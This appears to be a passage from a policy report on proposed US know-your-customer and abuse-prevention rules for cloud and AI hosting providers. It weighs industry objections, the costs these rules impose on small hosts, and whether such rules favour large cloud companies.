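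The i2Coalition and CCIA also doubted that the Commerce Department had the power to issue such a broad rule. They argued that the emergency law behind it protects the flow of information and doesn't cover transactions purely among Americans. If Congress wants lasting duties for cloud companies, it would be safer to write them into a statute that also settles the privacy and liability questions.

### Small and foreign providers

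The 2024 draft would have made American cloud providers responsible for their foreign resellers' checks. BSA says providers can't see into a reseller's systems and shouldn't have to judge whether it has made a good-faith effort. Providers could reasonably ask a reseller for an independent audit and act on clear evidence of abuse. Microsoft's proposed international baseline would go further by making foreign providers answer to their own governments.

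The United States has more influence over large foreign data centres, which need American chips, than over a small host that already has a few of them. Ansari concludes that no method in the survey is adequate against a capable state that runs its own models. International rules can therefore make evasion more expensive for companies and criminals, but they shouldn't be expected to stop a government with its own data centres.

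Small providers could share some of the work. The Institute for Security and Technology's *IST Submits Comments on the Bureau of Industry and Security's Proposed Regulation* describes a study, with the Cyber Threat Alliance, of programmes to deter abuse that could exempt providers from identity checks. One option is a consortium whose members jointly pay for investigators and abuse-detection software that few could afford alone. A regulator would still need to inspect individual members, or a careless provider could benefit from the others' good reputation.

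### Whether the rules favour large clouds

When Microsoft published its proposals in December, Endicott (2026) wrote in *Microsoft spent years fueling the AI fire* that its push for rules "looks more like pulling up the ladder on smaller rivals". The research paper *Comprehensive AI governance* similarly cautions that licences or entry requirements may favour established companies at the expense of competition.

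A content-inspection duty could take a much larger share of revenue from small hosts than from large ones. Suppose it costs each host at least $500,000 a year for engineers, reviewers and legal advice. That minimum is 25 percent of revenue for a host that earns $2 million, but 0.025 percent for one that earns $2 billion.

Identity checks could also cost more than the US government expected. BIS estimated $39 and twenty minutes per customer. The i2Coalition cited a survey in which banks spent $500 to $4,500 and took 31 to 210 days on each review. Banks usually investigate more than a cloud company would need to, so their figures are probably too high for routine accounts. But they suggest that BIS's figure is too low for customers with complicated ownership.

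Honest users could also lose services. CCIA warned that the cost of identity checks would stop providers from offering the free protection that many small businesses and charities use against attacks that flood a website with traffic.

Still, large cloud companies haven't supported every rule that would burden their rivals. BSA, whose members include Microsoft, argued for narrower checks in 2024, and CCIA opposed the draft's whole approach. Microsoft also wants to spare smaller developers from government testing, although it has its own reasons to want a good supply of open-weight models, since it hosts them.

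A rule that benefits a company can also be good for the public, so it is more useful to ask which companies would have to pay for it. A duty to identify customers who buy enough computing to train a leading model would fall almost entirely on large providers, while a duty to inspect all prompts would fall hardest on small hosts. BSA's exemption for certified companies could help the largest clouds most, because they generally hold the certificates already.

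Lawmakers could reduce the disadvantage by giving small hosts more time, a free classifier and a standard audit. Exempting them completely would be risky because people banned by large hosts could move to them. Lawmakers could reasonably require even a host with five employees to block requests for help with a biological weapon if it runs a model that can provide that help.
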